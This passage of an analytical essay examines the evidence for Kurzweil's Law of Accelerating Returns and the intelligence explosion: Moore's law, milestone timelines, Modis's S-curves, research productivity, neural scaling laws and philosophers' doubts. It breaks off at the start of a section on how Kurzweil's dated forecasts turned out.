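Some critics question the trend itself. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), the Finnish computer scientist Ilkka Tuomi argued that Moore's law had no end in sight because it had never been valid. He wrote that people kept changing what it meant and chose the supporting data afterwards.

In 1965, Moore originally observed that the number of components on the chip with the lowest manufacturing cost per component was doubling every year. In 1975 he switched to the most complex chip that anyone could make and predicted a doubling every two years. By the 1980s people were quoting 18 months for the number of transistors, and in the 1990s they applied the same figure to the power of processors and then to computing power at a fixed cost. Over twenty years, doubling every year multiplies a quantity by about a million, doubling every 18 months by about 10,000,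 and doubling every two years by about 1,000.

Tuomi also went through the arithmetic in Moore's 1975 talk. Moore found that chips had become 20 times larger since 1959 and their components 32 times denser, which together allow 640 components on a chip. But he took the latest chip to have 64,000, close to his prediction of 65,000, and attributed the remaining factor of 100 to "circuit and device cleverness". That chip was a 16,384-bit memory device that Intel sold for only a few months. When Moore published the curve again in 1979, most of Intel's chips were 10 to 1,000 times below it.

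Tuomi is right that this is a loose way to confirm a prediction, but a fourfold error has only a small effect on the estimated growth rate. Going from one component in 1959 to 64,000 in 1975 takes 16 doublings in 16 years, or one every 12 months. If the true 1975 figure was about 16,000, it takes 14 doublings, or one every 14 months or slightly less.

Kurzweil published a response to Tuomi. Kurzweil's case rests on price-performance rather than transistor counts. Nordhaus's data support him on the main point, since they show that computing became trillions of times cheaper.

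Still, Tuomi's complaints about shifting definitions and selected data also apply to Kurzweil's graph. It plots famous machines, and its unit has changed from ordinary instructions to neural-network calculations to operations on 8-bit numbers. Each choice is defensible, but the two changes of unit after 2000 both make growth look faster.

Tuomi's economic argument is harder for Kurzweil to answer. Tuomi says that chip makers worked under very unusual conditions for four decades. Supply ran ahead of demand, and the microprocessor let manufacturers pass most of the cost of designing complex systems on to software developers. If those conditions explain the pace of growth, that pace was specific to one industry in one period, and there is no reason to expect it from evolutionary processes in general. Kurzweil's graph can't show whether this explanation is right, because most of the growth it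 plots took place in that same industry.

### Does a new paradigm always arrive?

Kurzweil expects another paradigm to take over whenever progress in computing slows. The economist Arnold Kling pointed out that a successor to the flat silicon chip would have to exist and also get cheaper at the old rate. Kurzweil named several possible successors but, according to Kling, gave no reason to expect any of them to get cheaper that fast. Economists consider it dangerous to use an autoregressive model, which predicts a quantity from its own past values, when the structure that produced those values is changing, and Kling compared Kurzweil's forecast to this practice.

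The four past transitions are weaker evidence that future ones will succeed than they seem. If one knew only that all four had succeeded, Laplace's rule of succession would give the next transition a five-in-six chance of success, and the next four only a five-in-nine chance of all succeeding. Kurzweil also chose computing as his example because its transitions had worked. Aircraft became much faster when they switched from propellers to jets, but airliners today fly no faster than those of the 1960s.

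The transitions also don't all follow the pattern Kurzweil describes, in which a new method replaces one that is nearing its limit. In Nordhaus's data, relay computers date from 1939 to 1944 and vacuum-tube computers begin in 1942. Engineers hardly had time to reach the relay's limits, and they dropped it because tubes were much faster.

The change from tubes to transistors fits the pattern best, but it also shows what the sixth paradigm, three-dimensional computing, lacked. Transistors were already on sale in radios when tubes reached their limit, so factories and customers existed before computers needed them. Three-dimensional computing was at a much earlier stage when Kurzweil thought flat chips were ten to 15 years from their limits. He could point to dozens of projects, several with small working systems, but a laboratory demonstration is weak evidence that a technology will ever be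 cheap.

Kurzweil is also confident for a more general reason. He argues that innovation draws on relatively unbounded resources, unlike a rabbit population growing in a new habitat. The years since clock speeds stalled are a good test of this argument. Engineers kept finding new ideas, and parallel chips, special-purpose processors and shorter number formats are the kind of ingenuity he had in mind. In *The End of Moore's Law*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks declares the law over after fifty years and expects its end to open up new opportunities, which is close to Kurzweil's view of how paradigms change.

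The resource that ran short in 2004 was the ability to remove heat from a small piece of silicon. More ideas made the slowdown milder but did not restore the old rate of progress. The supply of ideas can be unlimited even as each new one takes more effort to find or helps less than the last.

Whether GPUs and AI chips count as a sixth paradigm depends on how the term is defined. If they do, a successor arrived roughly when Kurzweil predicted, but its price-performance has taken two to four years to double, compared with the roughly one year his formula required. If they don't, the fifth paradigm has been slowing for some twenty years, about as long as vacuum-tube computers lasted, and nothing has replaced it yet.

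## Timelines of evolution and technology as evidence

Kurzweil's computing plot covers little more than a century, but his broadest claim is that biology and technology form a single evolutionary process that has been accelerating for nearly four billion years, from the first living things to the World Wide Web. If he is right, two slow decades in the chip industry matter less, because the acceleration has a more fundamental cause than the economics of chipmaking.

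In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil divides evolution into six epochs. Information took the form of patterns in atoms in the first epoch, DNA in the second, brain activity in the third, and hardware and software in the fourth. DNA guided the evolution of brains, which in turn designed machines. In the last two epochs, which he places in the future, human intelligence merges with its technology and then spreads through the universe.

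The part of this sequence that has already happened is hard to dispute, since people had to evolve before anyone could build a computer. But the stages could have followed one another in that order at any speed. Kurzweil's evidence about the speed is a chart called "Countdown to Singularity".

### How the chart works

Each point on the chart is an event, plotted by how many years ago it happened on the horizontal axis and how many years passed before the next event on the list on the vertical axis. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the years by ten. By Kurzweil's dates, complex cells appeared two billion years after the origin of life, and the Web appeared fourteen years after the personal computer. The events in between form a fairly straight line, with no obvious bend where biology gives way to technology.

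The notes to the chart *Countdown to Singularity* cite respectable sources for its dates: specialist papers on fossils and human origins, an encyclopedia of science and technology, and a computer museum's timeline. But the notes give no rule for choosing which events to include, and that choice determines the gaps between them.

The choice of events can make a steady pace look like acceleration. Suppose one notable thing has happened every year since the Stone Age, so the pace has never changed. A chronicler picks one event from the last ten years, one from the ninety years before that, one from the nine hundred years before that, and so on. The chosen events might fall 5, 50, 500, 5,000 and 50,000 years ago.

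| Years before the present | Years to the next event on the list |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 45,000 |
| 5,000 | 4,500 |
| 500 | 450 |
| 50 | 45 |

Every gap is nine-tenths of the time from the earlier event to the present, so the points lie on a straight line on Kurzweil's axes. If the chronicler had listed every event, all the gaps would be one year and the line would be flat. The slope comes entirely from covering the distant past in less detail. Events that occur at a constant pace produce a sloping straight line whenever an event's chance of being listed is inversely proportional to its age.

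The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has suggested that timelines of history may only seem to converge on the present because of how people divide their memory among past events.

Memory is one reason events crowd toward the present on these timelines, but older rocks also preserve fewer fossils, and older societies left fewer records. Kurzweil's biological events also follow a single lineage, from mammals to primates, the human family, the genus *Homo* and finally modern humans. Each group is part of the one before, so it must have started later. A timeline of mammals, carnivores, the cat family and the domestic cat would crowd toward the present as well.

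### Fifteen lists, one collector

Kurzweil replies that the straight line does not depend on his own selection of events. He plots fifteen lists of key events on the same axes, including those of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The lists differ in details, which thickens the line, but the points from each list slope the same way.

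Kurzweil's fifteen lists are less independent than they appear. The physicist Theodore Modis gathered fourteen of them for his own study, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002). Two of the fifteen are Modis's own, and he acknowledges that the other sources influenced the first of these. He also supplied the exact dates for several of the others.

Most of the lists can't be used to test whether technology continued the acceleration of biology. Only six of the fourteen lists in Modis's paper include anything from the last thousand years, apart from entries for the present day. The rest are mostly histories of life or of human ancestors.

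Sagan's list is a real example of the chronicler's habit. He compressed the history of the universe into a calendar year, so that a day stands for about 41 million years and a second for about 475 years. From the first worms to the first hominids, the list has fifteen entries about 41 million years apart, one for each day. From the first dynasties of Egypt onwards, it has eleven entries roughly 475 years apart, one for each second. The pace is steady within each stretch and accelerates only between them, as the calendar moves from days to seconds. Modis noticed that Sagan seemed to be filling in time slots, but kept the list.

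The events on the *Britannica* list become rarer over a long stretch of animal history. The list has nine events from the arrival of plants on land, 420 million years ago, to the mass extinction 66 million years ago. The first four gaps between them average 35 million years and the last four 54 million. Modis also found no acceleration over a long period: important events came at a roughly constant rate for almost 800 million years, until about 20 million years ago. Such a plateau is easy to overlook on a graph that spans nine powers of ten.

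Agreement among lists removes errors that differ from one author to the next, but not a bias that the authors share. All these authors were modern humans, and most were recounting how modern humans came to exist.

### A singularity at any date

The line on Kurzweil's chart reaches zero when extended to the present. The journalist Kevin Drum extended it in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), complaining that the chart stopped about thirty years short. He found that, by August 2005, inventions important enough to count should have been arriving about a week apart.

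Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, took the argument further in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium. He imagined Benjamin Franklin drawing the same chart in 1800 and finding that the singularity was due that year. Anyone at any other point in history would have found it equally close.

Modis's list of 25 milestones supports Kelly. Counting back from 2000, each gap between milestones is 17 to 90 per cent of the time before the present. If the list ends at the steam engine and the count starts from 1800, the range is 17 to 92 per cent. The two charts would look almost the same, but the second would point to a singularity two centuries earlier.

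Kurzweil answered Drum by email that "it isn't valid to extend a log-log plot". He said the chart shows only that something accelerated in the past, and that anyone who wants to project the trend should use an ordinary time axis, as he had done for the time new communication technologies took to reach mass use. This is a fair answer to Drum, but it means the chart can't be used to predict when future events will happen.

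The chart also doesn't show exponential growth. When every gap is a fixed fraction of the time remaining, events pile up without limit at the end, like the doublings in Yudkowsky's halving series. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* describes the curve as a hyperbola with a mathematical singularity. The pace doubles each time the time remaining halves, which takes 500 years when a thousand years remain but ten years when twenty remain. Kurzweil's doubling of the pace every decade would match this curve only briefly. Extended backwards, that rate would make progress a thousand years ago about 10^30 times slower than today.

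Kelly's objection does not touch Good's intelligence explosion, which never relied on past trends.

### The same milestones as evidence of a slowdown

Modis used these lists to argue that change was about to slow down. He first used 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues, but critics objected that the choice might be biased. He then collected thirteen lists with 302 dates in total. One list was his own, which he added because the others included little about the twentieth century. He sorted the dates into time slots that grew longer toward the past, choosing them so that each contained one cluster, which gave him 28 "canonical milestones". Kurzweil reprints them as a cleaned-up picture of acceleration.

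To measure complexity, Modis started from a definition:

importance = complexity added × time until the next milestone

He then assumed that all the milestones were equally important, which makes the complexity added by each one inversely proportional to the gap after it. A milestone followed by a gap of 50 years added ten times as much complexity as one followed by a gap of 500.

He expected this growth to have a ceiling because, although complexity breeds more complexity, too many connections can leave a system unable to adapt. He therefore compared an exponential curve with a logistic curve, the standard formula for an S-curve, whose growth rate rises to a peak and then falls symmetrically. Both fitted, with confidence levels of 70 per cent for the logistic curve and 30 per cent for the exponential. The logistic curve's growth peaked at milestone number 27.89, or about 1990.

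The two curves gave very different forecasts. On the logistic curve, the next milestones would come around 2038, 2083 and 2152. On the exponential, the next three gaps between milestones would be 13, 6 and 3 years, and all future milestones would arrive within 26 years. Modis thought this absurd, which gave him another reason to prefer the logistic curve. He also inferred from the curve's symmetry that the universe will last roughly another 15 billion years, though the spacing of milestones on lists is weak evidence for so large a claim.

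According to *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History*, Modis's data could fit either the first half of a logistic curve or a run-up to a singularity.

### Holding Modis to his own standard

Modis has been a harsh critic of Kurzweil. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), a response to *The Singularity Is Near*, he recalls keeping his distance from believers in the singularity because they sounded unscientific. He adds that the BBC's science programme *Horizon* found even his own publications "too speculative". In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he writes more specifically that Kurzweil and his followers tend to neglect precise definitions, careful checking of data and estimates of uncertainty.

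Those are good tests, and Modis's own method does badly on them. He defines complexity by how short the gaps between milestones are, and has no separate measurement to check it against. The spacing also depends heavily on how many milestones he kept. Placing 28 milestones evenly on a logarithmic scale, from 15 billion years ago to 1995, makes each gap 2.2 times shorter than the last, which is close to the factor of 2.1 from his exponential fit.

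The slowdown rests on even less evidence. The exponential and logistic curves differ noticeably only near the peak, and the gaps between milestones there come from Modis's own list. Modern physics came 125 years after the industrial revolution, the group containing DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy came 50 years later, and the Internet came 45 years after that. The last two gaps are nearly equal, so the acceleration seems to stop. But Kurzweil also counts the personal computer, 14 years before the Web. Adding it would split the last gap into about 31 and 14 years, and the gaps would keep shrinking.

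Modis also had to guess some of the uncertainties. Where a cluster contained only one entry, as in the last hundred years, he gave it the average error of the other clusters. He acknowledged that his confidence levels left out other errors, including those from treating all milestones as equally important.

About twenty years later, Modis checked the forecasts in an update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. The exponential implied milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he had seen none. He now put the logistic forecast at about 2033, apparently because he counted from the Internet milestone in 1995 instead of from 2000. He suggested that the next milestone might combine AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

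This is evidence against the exponential he tested, but that curve was exponential in the number of milestones. In calendar time, it is another series of shrinking gaps that add up to a finite span. Kurzweil's claim that the pace doubles every decade gives different dates. If the pace was one milestone per 45 years in 1995, the next milestone would come around 2015 and another around 2024. Whether the world passed none, one or two milestones in that time depends on who is judging.

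Modis has since changed his judgement. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, used a new list of 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI, and expected the next around 2050 to 2052. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, dates the AI milestone to 2023, at least ten years before the logistic forecast. The 28-year gap between the Internet and AI is shorter than the gap before it, so by his measure complexity grew faster after the supposed peak of 1990. He had grouped nanotechnology and bioengineering with AI in the update, but now assigns them to the milestone expected around 2050.

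The fitted peak has moved too. The table includes Richard Coren's list of 13 evolutionary transitions, which Modis analysed in 2002 as independent support. The date in the last row comes from interpolating between the Internet and AI.

| List | Number of milestones | Position of the fitted peak | Date of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coren | 13 | 12.83 | about 1860 |
| Modis, 2002 | 28 | 27.89 | about 1990 |
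| Modis, 2026 | 14 | 13.71 | about 2015 |

All three peaks fall just before the last milestone on the list. Kelly's criticism of Kurzweil therefore also applies to Modis, except that on Modis's curve the peak is always near, rather than the singularity.

The 2026 paper reports a close match between curve and data, with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be perfect). But eight of the thirteen fitted values are about 3 per cent of the largest or less, so the score mostly reflects how well a curve with three adjustable constants passes through the last five points. Modis also finds that annual world population growth peaked in 1997, 23 to 25 years before his complexity curve peaks, which is about the time a newborn takes to grow up. He says this does not prove causation. With a free choice of time lag, one can line up any two curves with a single peak.

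Modis has made wrong forecasts of better-measured quantities using S-curves. In 2012 he repeated his 2005 forecasts that Internet use had reached its ceiling in the United States, at 72 per cent of the population, and would level off at 33 per cent outside the United States and the European Union, at least until a later wave of growth. By 2024 more than 90 per cent of Americans and about two-thirds of the world's people were online. Even when a logistic curve describes growth well, it can give the wrong ceiling while the growth is still under way.

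### Is it one process?

A straight line through biological and technological events would be weak evidence for a common mechanism even if nobody disputed them. The events before agriculture are mostly new kinds of organism, and the later ones are inventions. Natural selection and engineering can both build on earlier results without following the same law of growth.

The claim is even weaker for Kurzweil's first epoch. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, distinguishes two patterns. In the earlier one, the development of the universe after the Big Bang, change slowed down. A single accelerating curve that starts with the Big Bang, like the one Modis fitted in 2002, treats both patterns as one.

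The order of the milestones is mostly secure, and change does seem to have roughly sped up within human history. Bias in the lists can't explain all of this acceleration, because stone tools survive well and archaeologists find much the same hand axes across hundreds of thousands of years. Measuring a rate would require deciding what counts as an event before looking at the dates, then searching every period equally hard. Predicting a date would also require a reason to expect the rate to follow a particular curve, and milestone lists don't provide one.

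## Research effort, computing power and diminishing returns

Lists of milestones leave out how much work each advance took. For some technologies, economists have records of both the progress and the research behind it, so they can test one link in the argument for accelerating growth, from research effort to better technology. Computer scientists have similar records for a second link, from computing power to intelligence. Both links show diminishing returns, and the dispute is about how quickly returns fall.

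### How much research a doubling takes

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured the first link with a simple ratio:

research productivity = growth rate of the technology ÷ effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers in a field is its research spending divided by the average earnings of highly educated workers. Money spent on equipment therefore counts as the researchers it could have hired. Many economic models assume that research productivity is constant, in which case a fixed number of researchers can produce exponential growth forever.

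Chips are the best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?". Transistor counts doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, while the research effort of the main chip companies and their equipment suppliers rose 18-fold. Because the growth rate stayed the same, research productivity fell 18-fold. Other ways of adding up the industry's spending give a fall of 8-fold to 26-fold. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold fall, but this mostly reflects the company's own growth, since Intel was young in 1971 and did only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research.

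| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1971–2014 | 18 times | 18 times | 0.2 |
| Corn, seed research | 1969–2009 | 23 times | 52 times | 7.2 |
| Soybeans, seed research | 1969–2009 | 23 times | 19 times | 6.3 |
| Wheat, seed research | 1969–2009 | 6 times | 12 times | 6.8 |
| Cotton, seed research | 1969–2009 | 11 times | 4 times | 2.5 |
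| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9 times | 5 times | – |
| Breast cancer, clinical trials | 1975–2006 | 16 times | 23 times | – |
| Heart disease, clinical trials | 1968–2011 | 24 times | 25 times | – |
| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23 times | 41 times | 3.4 |

The crop figures compare yield growth with spending on better seeds. Including research on pesticides and other crop protection makes the declines in research productivity smaller, and on that measure cotton research became more productive.

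In medicine, the researchers counted new drugs or years of life saved instead of percentage growth, because life expectancy rises by a roughly fixed amount each decade. In 1985, each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure was just over one. But it had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so progress in a field can get easier before it gets harder. The size of the decline also depends on which papers count as research effort. If all publications on cancer count, not only clinical trials, productivity fell by a factor of just 1.2.

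The last column gives β, the measure of rising difficulty from the economics of research. Each doubling of a technology takes 2^β times as much research as the one before. Chips had the mildest diminishing returns of any field in the table, with a factor of about 1.15, compared with more than ten for the US economy. Their research productivity still fell a long way because the industry went through 21 doublings, whereas crop yields only roughly doubled. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019), in their *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, recalculated the figures with two other measures of wages, and β for chips stayed at 0.2.

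### What the larger workforce explains

Growing research effort can produce a straight line on a logarithmic graph, just as a technology that speeds up its own improvement can. Suppose the chip industry had kept its research effort at the 1971 level, so that each doubling of transistor counts took 15 per cent longer than the last. The tenth doubling would have taken seven years. Transistor counts would have doubled only about ten times by 2014, rising about 1,000-fold instead of 3 million-fold.

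These figures already include the benefit of better tools. Engineers in 2014 had far better computers and design software than engineers in 1971, yet the industry needed 18 times as much research to maintain the same pace. Better tools may have helped a great deal, but the difficulty of the problems grew faster than the tools improved. The steady exponential is therefore weak evidence for Kurzweil's first feedback loop, in which each generation of technology speeds up work on the next.

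Kurzweil could fairly answer that the extra effort is part of his law, because cheaper computing attracts more spending. Bloom and colleagues similarly attribute the chip industry's growing research budgets to computing's many uses, which made better chips worth the rising cost of inventing them. But in Kurzweil's second model, a large rise in spending makes progress much faster, whereas for chips it only kept progress steady.

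Whether ideas are getting harder to find also depends on the unit used to measure progress. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on the paper by Bloom and colleagues, questions why exponential growth should be the standard of comparison. The next doubling of a modern chip adds millions of times as many transistors as a doubling did in the early 1970s, so it is not surprising that it takes more people. If one counts transistors added instead of percentage growth, research productivity rose about 165,000-fold between 1971 and 2014. Bloom and colleagues accept that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Kurzweil's law is a claim about exponential growth, so that is the right question to ask about it.

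### The complexity brake

Six years before these measurements, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves had argued in *MIT Technology Review* that science slows down as it gets deeper, an effect they called the "complexity brake". Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes their claim that understanding a natural system better usually requires more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. They thought the brain was an especially hard case because evolution had shaped each of its circuits separately.

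Allen and Greaves disputed Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity. They argued that faster hardware would not be enough, because someone also has to write the software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out their argument step by step. The software could come from a scientific understanding of the brain, from copying brains, or from building an equivalent from scratch, and they thought all of these unlikely by 2045. AI Impacts comments that the argument is too qualitative to evaluate. Slow progress towards a distant goal doesn't show that the goal is out of reach by a particular date unless one can measure both the speed and the distance.

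Kurzweil replied in the same magazine, and the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints extracts from both sides. Allen and Greaves had written that the Law of Accelerating Returns is not a physical law and that laws like it "work until they don't". Kurzweil compared it to thermodynamics, where nobody can predict the path of a single gas molecule but the behaviour of the whole gas is highly predictable. He thinks individual research projects are similarly unpredictable, while the overall trend in computing is highly predictable.

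The comparison with a gas shows that a trend can be predictable even when its parts are not. Physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the motion of its molecules, but nobody has derived the growth rate of computing from the behaviour of engineers. Research can also get harder as the easy improvements are used up, which has no equivalent in a gas. And research projects in one industry share the same physics and suppliers, so a problem such as overheating can slow them all at once.

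Kurzweil's answer about the brain is stronger. He estimates that the part of the genome containing the brain's design amounts to tens of millions of bytes. Specifying each of the brain's circuits separately would take hundreds of trillions of bytes, so most of the structure must consist of repeated patterns, with learning adding the rest.

That limits how much design there is to discover, but it doesn't show how hard the discovery will be. A short recipe can have results that are very hard to work out, as the definition of Graham's number shows. Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain* cites the neuroscientist Christof Koch on the 2 million neurons of the visual cortex. He estimated that working through their possible interactions would take about 10 million years, even allowing for Moore's law. Kurzweil's point about repetition is a good reason to think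 nobody needs to examine them all. A commenter on Kling's post similarly argued that the world seemed hopelessly complex until Newton simplified it.

The complexity brake may well be slowing neuroscience, but AI research has largely avoided it, so the argument now looks less important for AI than it did in 2011. Engineers built today's language models by training large neural networks on text, without first gaining the deep understanding of cognition that Allen and Greaves thought necessary. Allen and Greaves had considered building AI from scratch unlikely to succeed soon. The success of this approach doesn't vindicate Kurzweil's plan either, since he expected brain scans to supply many of the methods.

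### Chess ratings and the choice of scale

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, used chess to test the second link. In a post for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, he plotted the Elo ratings of chess programs from the 1980s to about 2018. The ratings rose in a nearly straight line, even though both hardware and algorithms had improved exponentially.

Felten asks what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess. If the rate of improvement were proportional to the logarithm of a machine's intelligence, intelligence at time T would grow like T log T, barely faster than a straight line, and there would be no intelligence explosion. He considers such diminishing returns very plausible but accepts that nobody knows.

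This pattern is to be expected in chess, where a program looks ahead by examining possible moves, the replies to them, the replies to those and so on. Each extra move of depth multiplies the number of positions by a roughly constant factor, so exponentially faster hardware lets the program search a few moves deeper each decade. Many other search problems have the same structure.

But the straight line also depends on the Elo scale, which is logarithmic. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64 per cent, or odds of about 1.8 to 1. A program that gains 40 points a year therefore doubles its odds against a fixed opponent every three years and improves them 1,000-fold over thirty years.

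Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who doubts that growth will run away, makes the same point about intelligence in general in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). An exponential becomes a straight line if you measure its logarithm, so "exponential growth in intelligence" means little until someone specifies the scale. Walsh calls this a quibble and assumes that some reasonable scale exists.

Whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale used to measure intelligence, so the shape of the curve on one scale can neither refute nor establish an intelligence explosion. For machines that design machines, the useful measure is how long the next improvement takes. If a new system halves the time needed to design its successor, that is true whatever units are used to measure its intelligence. Chess ratings don't measure design time, so Felten's data show that his scenario is possible,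 but not that machine design follows it.

### What ten times as much computing buys

The best-measured link between computing power and performance is now in neural networks. A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text, and its average error is called its loss. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI reported that loss falls in a regular way as developers use more computing power, a pattern known as a scaling law.

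In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula:

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 is the error that would remain no matter how large the model became, because text is never fully predictable. Training takes about 6 × N × D calculations.

DeepMind's model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives a loss of 1.94. With ten times as much computing power, developers could make both numbers about 3.2 times larger, and the loss would fall to 1.86. A loss of 1.94 is about the uncertainty of a choice among 6.9 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 1.86 is about that of a choice among 6.5.

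That is a fall of less than 4 per cent in the total loss, but the part above 1.69 falls by about 30 per cent. Another tenfold increase removes about 30 per cent of what is left. Halving the avoidable error takes roughly 90 times as much computing. (In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI found problems with the original fit. Their corrected constants give a fall of about a third for each tenfold increase.)

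By 2025 developers were supplementing this kind of training with large amounts of computing for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, and for letting models reason at length before answering. Test scores again tend to rise by similar amounts each time computing grows by the same factor, until they approach a ceiling. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Devvrit Khatri and colleagues fitted S-curves to the pass rates of models in reinforcement learning. A pass rate can't exceed 100 per cent, so a curve of this shape doesn't show that ability itself has reached a limit.

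Each scaling law also assumes a fixed training method. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods had halved the computing needed to reach a given loss about every eight months. That improvement came from researchers' work, so a forecast based only on computing power would miss it.

Steady, small gains in accuracy on single steps can become large gains on long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes 37 per cent of such tasks. At 99.9 per cent, it finishes 90 per cent of them. This improvement of 0.9 percentage points per step raises the length of task that the system completes half the time from about 70 steps to about 700. The example is only an illustration, because real systems can sometimes notice and correct their mistakes.

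### Walsh's and Thorstad's doubts

Walsh expected machines to reach superhuman intelligence within 30 or 40 years. He doubted only that they would then improve themselves at an exponential rate. One reason he gave was that speed isn't intelligence, which he illustrated with Vinge's example of a dog that thinks very fast. Another was that human intelligence is one point on a range that starts with the cockroach, so reaching it need not trigger anything special.

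He gives more weight to the difference between getting better at a task and getting better at improving. Deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but people still had to improve deep learning itself. Similarly, humans find it much easier to learn a new skill than to become better learners in general. This described AI well in 2016. It is less accurate now that AI systems write code for AI research, though writing code is only part of improving deep learning.

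Walsh also points out that a system can improve forever without becoming more than twice as intelligent, if each generation improves by only half as much as the last. Yudkowsky's halving series follows the same pattern, but it halves the time between gains instead of their size.

Gwern, an essayist, quotes a numerical version of this argument by the writer Ramez Naam. Naam assumes that designing a mind takes effort in proportion to the square of its intelligence, and concludes that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. But if the baseline is what the team has already achieved, building something twice as intelligent as itself, the AI can design a successor about 2.8 times as intelligent as the team. The following generations reach 3.4 and 3.7 times the team's intelligence, and the series levels off at four. A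 weaker form of Naam's conclusion, that improvement levels off, therefore holds if each generation has the same amount of time and has to start from scratch.

Walsh's remaining arguments are about limits. Intelligence might have an upper limit, set by physics or by some regularity in complex systems, and that limit need not be far above the human level. Some problems are so hard that exponential improvement makes little difference, and no computer can solve some others. These limits exist, but a machine doesn't have to solve every problem to design better chips, and Walsh doesn't show that machine design is one of the impossible problems.

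The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, doubts the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, that good ideas become harder to find, that bottlenecks and physical limits slow growth, and that intelligence rises more slowly than computing power.

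If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit but the remaining tenth cannot speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. Such a bottleneck prevents growth from becoming infinite but still allows a tenfold speed-up.

Thorstad notes that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but he thinks it implausible that computers became that much more intelligent. He also cites Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing gave linear gains. He answers the objection that another measure might show faster growth by saying that nobody had provided a plausible one. That was a reasonable challenge in 2022, but researchers have since measured AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, and that length has grown exponentially.

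### Small gains with large effects

The philosopher David Chalmers argues for an intelligence explosion using what he calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He suggests that a 10 per cent gain might even produce a gain of more than 10 per cent in the next system. As an example, he argues that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing could help to design a computer while the average person could design nothing of importance.

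Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. He adds that intelligence differs from design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but couldn't have designed a computer. Both objections are sound. Small differences do sometimes have large effects, as the 100-step task shows, but an intelligence explosion requires this to happen round after round.

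Thorstad also criticises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's model, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to design effort divided by the difficulty of improvement. Bostrom supposed that roughly constant effort had doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months. If so, improvement gets easier as machines get better, and growth would become hyperbolic once machines supplied the effort themselves. Thorstad replies that the effort wasn't constant, because chip research had risen 18-fold.

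He is right about the history, but the correction is small. Bostrom's assumptions give a feedback exponent r of 2. If β is 0.2, r falls only to 1.8, still well above the threshold of 1.

### Are the returns diminishing fast enough?

Thorstad warns that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement. But the number of researchers could compound as well. In the chip industry, research effort had to rise by about 15 per cent with each doubling of computing power to keep the pace steady. If AI did all the research and each doubling made it possible to run twice as many AI researchers, effort would rise by 100 per cent. After twenty doublings, the next would take 16 times as much research as the first, but there would be a million times as many researchers.

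This degree of diminishing returns makes little difference to Yudkowsky's halving series. If each doubling of speed takes 15 per cent more thought than the last, the total comes to about 4.7 years instead of four. The same limits on building and testing apply as in the original series.

The answer changes if more computing power does less for research. Suppose, for illustration, that developers use it to train a single better model, and that the model's research output is inversely proportional to its avoidable error. Under the 2022 scaling law, doubling the computing power then raises research output by about 11 per cent. That is less than the 15 per cent needed, so each doubling would take longer than the last. With Felten's logarithm, output would eventually rise even less per doubling. Nobody has shown that research ability follows either rule, but with returns like these it matters greatly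 whether developers use computing power to add researchers or to improve them.

The 15 per cent figure is also an average for one industry between 1971 and 2014. Bloom and colleagues assumed that chips improved at a steady rate, and they point out that any recent slowdown would make the fall in research productivity larger. Their figures cover research spending but not the cost of building factories, now billions of dollars per plant. Chips are also the most favourable case they found. In a field where each doubling takes ten times as much research as the last, as in the US economy as a whole, doubling the number of researchers each time would fall far short.

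## How dated forecasts have turned out

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes the world of 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in detail. He based its forecasts on the Law of Accelerating Returns, so their accuracy is a loose test of the law. People have scored his predictions for 2009 and 2019.

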